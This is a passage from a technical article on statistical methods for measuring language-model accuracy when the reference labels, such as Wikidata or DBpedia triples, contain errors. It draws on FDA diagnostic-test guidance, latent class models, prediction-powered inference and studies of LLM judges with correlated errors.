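The recheck corrects the specificity in both cases. But if the graph lists no false members, the recall was already correct, and the recheck makes it too high. It adds the 36 unlisted members that the model found, but not the four that the model and the graph both missed, so the recall changes from 54/60 to 90/96. If the graph lists nine false members, the recheck brings the recall closer to the true value but leaves it too low. An evaluator who doesn't know how many false members the graph lists can't tell whether the recheck made the recall more or less accurate.

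The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, advises against the procedure. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an imperfect established test agree on 211 and disagree on nine. A perfect resolver agrees with the new test on eight of the nine, which raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%.

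The same example includes the true condition of all 220 people, so we can calculate the error. Both tests were wrong on the same seven people, missing six who had the condition and wrongly diagnosing one who did not. The new test's true accuracy is 212/220, or 96.4%, so the original agreement was closer to the truth than the revised figure. Its true sensitivity is 86.3%, but the revised table would give 97.8%.

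According to the FDA's nonbinding guidance on diagnostic tests, there is no known valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by rechecking only the cases where the new test and the reference disagree, even if the recheck is always right. The FDA also objects that the revised labels depend partly on the new test's results, because those results determine which labels are rechecked. The same statistical argument applies when a language model is checked against a knowledge graph.

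Later reviews take the same position. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference and reports that discrepant analysis is usually not recommended because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (Weissfeld, Baselski and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as still common but discouraged because it favours the new test.

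*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* evaluates a test for two kinds of bacteria that cause pneumonia, and shows how rechecking only the disagreements can make a test look more accurate. For one of the bacteria, the new test disagreed with the reference on three of 58 samples. After retesting, its sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. The revised table also shows 14 positive results from the new test instead of 12, but relabelling the three samples could not have changed that number.

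Researchers can investigate disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of further tests on the disputed samples but calculates the panel's performance from the original results. Reported the same way, Allen and Groth's audit would leave GPT-4's accuracy against Wikidata at 0.83 and list the 48 false labels separately.

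### Reporting percent agreement

The FDA also recommends using "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity" when the reference is not good enough to establish who has the condition. The calculation is the same, but the recommended names don't imply that the reference is always right.

GPT-4 accepted 310 of the 400 entities that Wikidata lists, a positive percent agreement of 77.5% (95% confidence interval 73% to 81%). It rejected 354 of the 400 that Wikidata doesn't list, a negative percent agreement of 88.5% (85% to 91%). Both intervals treat the cases as independent. Evaluators also need to state the direction of the comparison, because Wikidata lists 87% of the entities that GPT-4 accepted, while GPT-4 accepted only 77.5% of those that Wikidata lists.

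The FDA asks for the full table of counts, a description of the reference and both percentages. It discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone. *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016) gives an example in which a useful test and a useless one both have an overall accuracy of 77%.

Like the other scores, percent agreement depends on the sample. In the FDA's example, quadrupling the number of people without the condition lowers positive percent agreement from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed.

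### Checking a sample of the agreements

Auditors also have to check some of the agreements to estimate the model's true accuracy. The FDA accepts a design in which auditors check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, provided the final verdicts come from a reliable source.

Nobody has published such a check for Allen and Groth's data, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose adjudicators recheck a random 200 of the 664 agreements and find six in which GPT-4 and Wikidata are both wrong. That 3% rate suggests about 20 shared errors among all 664.

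| | Cases | Checked | Model wrong | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 136 | 136 | 88 | 48 |
| Agreements (hypothetical) | 664 | 200 | about 20 | about 20 |
| All cases | 800 | 336 | about 108 | about 68 |

GPT-4's estimated accuracy is then 1 − 108/800 = 0.865, and the estimated share of false labels is 68/800 = 8.5%. With six errors in 200, the 95% confidence interval for the shared error rate among the agreements is 1.4% to 6.4%, or about 9 to 42 cases. Across that interval, the estimated accuracy ranges from 0.84 to 0.88 and the share of false labels from 7.1% to 11.3%.

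These intervals apply only to the 800 test cases. If an evaluator treats those cases as a random sample from a larger collection, the interval for accuracy widens to about 0.84 to 0.89. The clustering of errors within classes would widen it further.

Weighting by group size is essential. GPT-4 was wrong in 94 of the 336 checked cases, which would give an accuracy of 0.72 without weighting. That figure is far too low because the auditors checked every disagreement but fewer than a third of the agreements.

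F1 also depends on whether the shared errors are among the positives or the negatives, so the auditors should record true positives and true negatives separately. Suppose the sample has 93 true positives, including two shared errors, and 107 true negatives, including four. Scaling up each group gives about 7 entities that the model and Wikidata both wrongly accepted and 13 members that both missed. The estimated F1 is 0.86, compared with 0.82 against Wikidata's labels and 0.88 after correcting only the disagreements.

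A large enough sample is informative even if it contains no errors. If adjudicators find no shared errors in 200 agreements, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5%, which would lower the accuracy by at most 1.2 points. If they check only 20 and find none, the rate could still be as high as 14%, or nearly 12 points of accuracy. Auditors can find more errors for the same effort by sampling heavily from agreements that other language models dispute, as long as they weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

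Adjudicators' mistakes matter more in an audit of agreements than in an audit of disagreements. If adjudicators wrongly reject 3% of true labels, they will report about six shared errors in 200 agreements even if there are none. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether sampling agreements removes the bias of discrepant analysis. Their caution is reasonable because the resolver in the studies they describe is an imperfect test, and its errors still bias the results after sampling removes the bias from ignoring agreements.

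### From the test sample to the whole graph

The estimate of 8.5% false labels describes Allen and Groth's balanced sample, in which each class has the same weight regardless of size and the unlisted entities came from a superclass. It does not mean that 8.5% of Wikidata's class memberships are wrong. Across the whole graph, most "no" labels concern obvious mismatches, and those labels are almost never false.

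The error rates for the two kinds of label also measure different things. In the hypothetical check, about 10% of the listed entities don't belong to their class, which helps estimate how many of the graph's memberships are false. About 7% of the unlisted entities do belong, which helps estimate how many memberships are missing.

The number of missing memberships depends on how many unlisted entities there are. Suppose these two rates apply to a class with 100 listed members in a superclass that also contains 10,000 unlisted entities. About 90 of the listed entities are true members, but so are about 700 of the unlisted ones, so the graph lists only 11% of the true members. In the balanced sample, the same rates make this share appear to be 93%.

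To estimate the graph's error rate, an evaluator first has to define the population, for example all "instance of" memberships in a particular copy of the graph. They can then draw memberships at random, or reweight an existing sample by the number of entities each part represents. Reweighting Allen and Groth's sample would require knowing the size of every class. With only 20 classes, the result could depend heavily on one or two large ones.

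### Correcting for a known error rate

Instead of checking agreements, an evaluator may already know from earlier work how accurate the graph's labels are. As before, Se_R and Sp_R are the graph's own sensitivity and specificity. With N cases in total, and TP, FP, FN and TN counted against the graph, the model's corrected recall and specificity are:

- recall = ((TP + FP) × Sp_R − FP) / (N × (Sp_R − 1) + TP + FN)
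- specificity = ((FN + TN) × Se_R − FN) / (N × Se_R − (TP + FN))

These formulas reverse the ones that predict how false labels distort a score. They hold only if the model's errors are independent of the graph's errors among both members and non-members.

In the hypothetical recheck of Wikidata, the formulas overestimate GPT-4's accuracy because its errors and Wikidata's are not independent. The recheck implies that Se_R is about 0.93 and Sp_R about 0.90. With these values, the formulas give GPT-4 a recall of 0.86, a specificity of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.90. But the recheck gave an accuracy of 0.865, and the audit had already ruled out anything above 0.89. If the errors were independent, GPT-4 and Wikidata would share only about 9 of them, whereas the recheck suggests about 20.

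Umemneku Chikere and colleagues identified seven correction methods, one of which gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single value. Bounds can be calculated without assuming that the model's errors are independent of the errors in the reference data, but they are often wide. If 8.5% of the labels are false and nothing is known about how they overlap with GPT-4's errors, GPT-4's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.915.

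When the reference's error rate is uncertain, researchers can repeat the correction for a range of plausible values. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, which evaluated a program that detects strokes in brain scans. Their reference was a consensus of radiologists, along with later scans and the patient's progress where available. The program's measured sensitivity was 59.2%, and the corrected estimates were stable across all the error rates consistent with the data. However, the analysis assumed that the reference's mistakes were unrelated to the program's output, so it doesn't show how the estimates would change if the two tended to make the same mistakes.

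Some assumed error rates are impossible. If a graph lists 50 of 1,000 entities as members of a rare class, its specificity for that class can't be as low as 94%, because the list of 50 would then have to include nearly 60 false members. The formula for recall would give a negative number of true members. A negative number rules out the assumed value, but a plausible number doesn't confirm it.

### Latent class models

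A latent class model estimates the accuracy of several labellers, such as a graph, a language model and a human annotator, without any true labels. It treats the true class as an unobserved ("latent") variable and estimates the error rates that best explain how often each combination of answers occurs.

A simple version shows how this works. Suppose that each labeller is right equally often on members and non-members, and that all their errors are independent. Write q_A for the accuracy of labeller A, and c_AB for twice the agreement rate between A and B, minus one. Then c_AB = (2q_A − 1) × (2q_B − 1), and with a third labeller C:

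(2q_A − 1)² = c_AB × c_AC / c_BC

For example, take a graph that is right on 90% of cases and two language models that are each right on 80%. If all the errors are independent, the graph agrees with each model on 74% of cases, and the two models agree with each other on 68%. The formula recovers the correct accuracies from these three agreement rates (74%, 74% and 68%).

Now suppose the two models learned from similar text and often make the same mistakes, so they agree on 84% of cases instead of 68%. Their accuracy and their agreement with the graph haven't changed. The formula now puts each model at 91% and the graph at 79%, which reverses the true order, because the models' shared mistakes raise their estimated accuracy.

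The wrong answer also fits the three agreement rates perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the fit. The same problem arises when accuracy can differ between members and non-members. Three labellers can produce eight combinations of answers, which provide seven independent frequencies. The model also has seven unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and specificity for each labeller. This leaves no information to test the assumption of independence.

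Some versions allow for correlated errors, but researchers have to specify the form of the correlation. According to Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, models that assume different forms can fit the data well and still give different accuracy estimates. The FDA gives the same warning and recommends reporting results for a range of models. Bayesian versions add outside information, such as expert opinion about one labeller's accuracy, so their results depend partly on that information.

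Another option is to combine several sources into a new reference by a rule fixed in advance, such as counting someone as a rugby international only if two official team records name them. The sources must be independent of each other and must not include the model under test, because its errors would then enter the reference.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines many cheap verdicts with a smaller number of reliable ones. An LLM judge might assess every case while people check only a random sample. The evaluator uses the sample to measure the judge's average mistake and subtracts it from the judge's overall result. If f is the judge's verdict and y the human one, with 1 for "the model is wrong" and 0 for "the model is right", the estimated error rate is:

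average of f over the cases that only the judge assessed + average of (y − f) over the cases that people checked

In an invented example, the judge assesses 1,000 cases and people check a random 200 of them. Among the other 800, the judge marks the model wrong in 10%. Among the 200, the judge missed eight of the model's errors and reported two that were not errors, so it understated the model's error rate by 6/200, or 3 percentage points. Adding this to the 10% gives an estimated error rate of 13%.

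The same estimate of 13% would have a margin of error of about 4.7 points if it came from the 200 human verdicts alone. Adding the judge reduces the margin to about 3.7 points, because the judge is usually right and people only need to estimate how often it is wrong. With a poor judge, the estimate would still be valid, but the margin could be wider than with human verdicts alone.

The graph's labels can replace the LLM judge, in which case every disagreement counts as a model error. Measured this way, GPT-4's error rate on Wikidata is 17%. In the hypothetical recheck, correcting for the 48 false labels among the disagreements lowers the rate by 6 points, and adding the 20 shared errors raises it by 2.5 points. The corrected rate is 13.5%, the same result as before.

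Prediction-powered inference and the weighted sample of agreements don't require the model's errors to be independent of the graph's or the judge's. Both methods measure how often the errors overlap by having people check cases, whereas the algebraic correction and the simple latent class model assume the amount of overlap. But the checkers must be right, and the cases they check must be a random sample. If they rely on the same mistaken article that caused the error in both the model and the graph, they will mark the wrong answer as correct, and the estimated accuracy will still be too high.

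## Using language models to check the graph

Audits mainly require people's time, so some researchers use language models as adjudicators, as in the Re-DocRED study. A model can replace a human adjudicator only if it detects false triples and does not repeat the errors of the graph and the classifier.

### FactCheck

To find out how well models recognise false triples, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, built a test called FactCheck. It contains 13,530 triples from three existing datasets:

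- FactBench has 2,800 triples, 54% of them true. The false ones are true triples that a program altered, keeping the right kinds of subject and object.
- YAGO has 1,386 triples from the graph of that name. Crowd workers labelled them and found 99% true.
- DBpedia has 9,344 triples, 85% of them true. At least three annotators labelled each one.

Only YAGO and DBpedia therefore contain mistakes that really occurred in a graph.

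Shami and colleagues tested five small models: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They used four methods. In the simplest, a model judges each triple from memory. The second and third use a more structured prompt, one with worked examples and one without. In the fourth, a program turns the triple into a sentence, searches Google for it and for related questions, and gives the model passages from the ten most relevant documents. The four models other than GPT-4o mini also vote, and a further model breaks ties.

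The table gives two F1 scores for each test, one for the "true" class and one for the "false" class.

| Dataset and method | GPT-4o mini | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, memory | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.75 |
| FactBench, web evidence | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
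| YAGO, memory | 0.48 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.02 | 0.42 / 0.02 | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.02 |
| YAGO, web evidence | 0.89 / 0.02 | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.93 / 0.02 |
| DBpedia, memory | 0.56 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.33 | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.37 |
| DBpedia, web evidence | 0.75 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.38 | 0.74 / 0.33 | 0.82 / 0.39 | 0.79 / 0.38 | 0.80 / 0.39 |

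With web evidence, the models did well on FactBench's artificial errors. On DBpedia's real errors, the evidence raised the scores for false triples only slightly, to between 0.33 and 0.39, compared with about 0.23 for tossing a coin for each triple. The majority vote did about as well as the better single models and rarely beat them.

The scores for true triples are less impressive than they look, because a program that answered "true" every time would score 0.92 on DBpedia and above 0.99 on YAGO, higher than any model or vote in the study. Some of the DBpedia labels may also be out of date. The triples come from an October 2015 copy of the graph, and FactCheck's labels apply as of that date, so a model with newer information can lose points for a correct answer.

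### When nearly every triple is true

About 14 of the 1,386 YAGO triples are false. Suppose a checker catches 13 of them and wrongly rejects only 10% of the true ones. It would reject 137 true triples and 13 false ones, so fewer than one in ten of its rejections would be correct, and its F1 for false triples would be 0.16. A person would still have to review all 150 rejections to find the 13 errors.

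The tested models did far worse than this imaginary checker. Shami and colleagues attribute the low scores to a bias towards answering "true", but this explains only part of their results. Qwen2.5, working from memory, scored 0.42 on YAGO's true triples, which implies that it accepted only about 27% of them and wrongly rejected around 1,000. Mistral with web evidence fits their explanation better. It accepted about 93% of the true triples, but its score of 0.02 on the false ones implies that it caught only about one of them.

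A model judge has an easier task reviewing only the disagreements between a classifier and a graph, because a much larger share of those labels are false. In Allen and Groth's audit, the adjudicator attributed 41% of the disagreements to errors in the graph. At that rate, a judge that recognised 90% of false labels and 90% of true ones would be right in about 86% of the cases where it rejected the graph's label. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, which is unlikely if both are language models.

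### Stronger models

The FactCheck models date from 2023 and 2024. Larger models of that period were not much better. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, on the same DBpedia triples. Working from memory, the model rejected 82% of the false triples but accepted only 52% of the true ones. GPT-4o did about as well.

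The table probably understates what a current model could do, because newer models make fewer factual errors. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory, and 55% fewer on questions answered with a search engine. Those questions didn't involve judging whether a triple is true, however, and nobody seems to have published FactCheck scores for the leading models of 2026.

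One recent comparison suggests that a model judge may still be more lenient than people. *GPTKB 2.0* is a graph of 38 million triples extracted from a language model. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), human judges labelled four of 200 sampled triples false (2.0%), while a language model with web search labelled five of 1,000 false in another sample (0.5%). With so few triples labelled false, much of the difference could be due to chance.

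### Why the judge can repeat the graph's mistakes

A mistake in Wikipedia can reach the graph, the classifier and the judge, since all three may draw on its articles. A judge with web search may also find the mistake online. To prevent this, FactCheck filters out search results from the graph's own source, such as Wikipedia. But other websites repeat Wikipedia's content, so the judge can still find the same mistake there.

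A model may also have learned the graph in training, since anyone can download Wikidata or DBpedia and include it in a training set. A model that has memorised a false triple will tend to confirm it. One precaution is to make the model rely only on a supplied text. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* tested this on 1,719 true biomedical statements and 1,719 artificial false ones. The model confirmed a statement only if it found direct proof in the text. Its precision was 88% and its recall 44%, so it accepted about 6% of the false statements but failed to confirm more than half of the true ones. A person would have to check the statements it did not confirm.

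Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Wrong answers matched more often between more accurate models.

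False labels in the test could explain part of this result. When a label is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error, and this happens most often with accurate models. The same problem affects any measurement of shared errors that assumes its reference labels are true.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. This judge model overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were incorrect. An audit with a judge weaker than the classifier would therefore tend to attribute too many errors to the classifier.

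### How much a second model helps

For yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so what matters is how often both models are wrong at once. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for false claims. If the two models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

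p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) built a neuroscience graph and kept a triple only if two models from different families both confirmed it, which removed 1,843 of 8,000 triples. If each model accepted 10% of false triples and their errors were independent, 1% of false triples would pass both checks. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' answers, 3.3% would pass, although the second model would still remove two thirds of the false triples that the first accepted.

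Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. In one version of the test, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. In another version, it was slightly higher across families. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two came from the same family.

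An evaluator can find some shared errors without reference labels by asking both models whether a bridge is a suspension bridge and, separately, whether it is not one. If both answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. In three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after adjusting for a general tendency to say yes. It can't detect a shared error when both models answer the two questions consistently but wrongly.

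Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority opinion of 100 people. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth from φ, the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

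Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. The panel matched its best member on this dataset and did worse on two others. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the figures may be less severe for plain facts.

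A test on legal questions had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but an auditor without the answer key would not know which one to believe.

Marchesin and colleagues, by contrast, found only limited overlap between the errors of four models on knowledge-graph triples. This is compatible with the other results, because a correlation of 0.25 or 0.4 leaves many errors that only one model makes. A second model is therefore worth consulting, but agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent adjudicators.

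### Finding false labels from many models' answers

Disagreement among many models can still help auditors find false labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question. The probability that a model matches the reference label is:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

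Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The probability is near c for weak models and approaches d for strong ones.

Stronger models should match a true label more often than weaker models do, and a false label less often. In the ten-bridge example, weaker models might match the graph's label that F is not a suspension bridge, while stronger ones use the hanging deck to answer yes. Land and Bikel therefore fit the curve to each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the question if d = 0 fits better.

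They applied this method to 114 models and seven benchmarks, some with factual questions and others that ask which of several chatbot replies is best. It flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled, excluding those that were a matter of opinion.

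The 3% applies to more than 18,000 questions, so the method missed about 550 faulty questions, compared with about 700 that it found. False labels that strong models repeat are especially hard for the method to find, because those models appear to be answering correctly.

GPT-5.4 decided which questions were faulty after reading arguments from strong models on each side. This check is not independent of the method, because both depend on the outputs of strong models. The method also flagged six questions from a graduate-level science test that experts had checked carefully. Land and Bikel suspect that weaker models guessed on these while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer, a pattern that a false label would also produce.

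To check a knowledge graph this way, an evaluator would need answers from many models to the same questions about class membership. In a test that did not involve knowledge graphs, 97% of the 100 most suspicious questions were mislabelled when 57 models were used, but the figure fell to 71% with only seven, the number that Allen and Groth tested. Even 71% would be a useful starting point for human reviewers.

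The same data can reveal models that agree with false labels unusually often. On the benchmarks about chatbot replies, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that scores chatbot replies), agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had flagged as wrong, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Its makers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have tuned it to do well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data is not public.

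Evaluators could use a similar check for knowledge graphs. If a model repeats far more of the labels that people have confirmed to be false than other models of similar ability do, it may have learned them from the graph.

### Models sort the triples and people judge them

Marchesin and colleagues give language models a different role. Models sort a graph's triples into groups, and people label a random sample from each group to estimate what share of the triples is true. The method has five steps:

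1. Four models judge every triple from memory. The triple's score is the share of models that accept it.
2. The program averages these scores over all the triples about an entity, and puts entities with similar averages into the same group, with at most ten groups.
3. It draws entities from each group in proportion to the group's size, and up to three triples about each entity.
4. People label those triples as true or false.
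5. The program weights each group's result by the group's share of the graph and adds the results. It repeats the sampling until the margin of error is no more than 5 percentage points.

The models' votes decide only which group a triple goes into. If they wrongly reject a true triple, it lands in a group with many suspicious triples, but a person who draws it will still label it true. Suppose that a graph has 1,000 triples, 850 of them true, and that the models accept 600 and reject 400. Of the 600, 95% are true, and of the 400, 70% are. Taking the models' word for it would put the graph's accuracy at 60%. Human labels from each group give the correct answer, apart from chance variation:

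0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%

If the models had voted at random, both groups would be 85% true and the weighted result would still be 85%. Useful votes reduce the number of labels needed because they make the triples within each group more alike. In this example, people need to label about 12% fewer triples than with a simple random sample of the same precision, while random votes would not reduce the labeling at all. The weighted estimate from agreements and disagreements works for the same reason.

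| Dataset | Share of triples that are true | Labels needed without groups | Labels needed with the models' groups | Labels needed with perfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL (sports facts) | 91% | 116 | 54 | 42 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 224 | 195 | 46 |
| FactBench (a different mix) | 28% | 252 | 200 | 102 |

The figures are averages over 1,000 repetitions. The saving in people's time ranged from 11% to 54%, depending on the dataset and on whether the comparison method used no groups or grouped entities by their number of triples. On NELL, the estimated cost fell from $1,987 to $926, including about $1 for the models. The saving was smallest on DBpedia, where the models' votes were a poor guide to which entities had errors. For graphs of 20 million triples, Marchesin and colleagues had the four models judge only 50,000 and trained small programs to imitate them on the rest, which saved up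 to 15%.

The same models gave poor results when Marchesin and colleagues used their verdicts directly. DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 47% of the DBpedia triples, although 85% were true, a relative error of 45%. Llama 3.1 accepted 57% of the false NELL triples. Its overall acceptance rate of 88% was close to the true figure of 91% only because the true triples it rejected nearly balanced the false ones it accepted.

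The estimates from human labels were also off, averaging 92% on NELL and 87% on DBpedia, one and two points too high respectively. Random errors should nearly average out over 1,000 repetitions, so the likely cause is the rule for when to stop sampling. A sample that happens to contain few errors has a narrower margin of error, so sampling stops sooner when the graph looks better than it is. Fixing the number of labels in advance would avoid this bias.

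The method estimates how many of a graph's triples are false, but not how many true triples are missing. To estimate missing class memberships, an evaluator would have to apply it to pairs of entities and classes that the graph doesn't link. Good groups could save even more effort there, because almost all such pairs are rightly absent, but Marchesin and colleagues did not test this.
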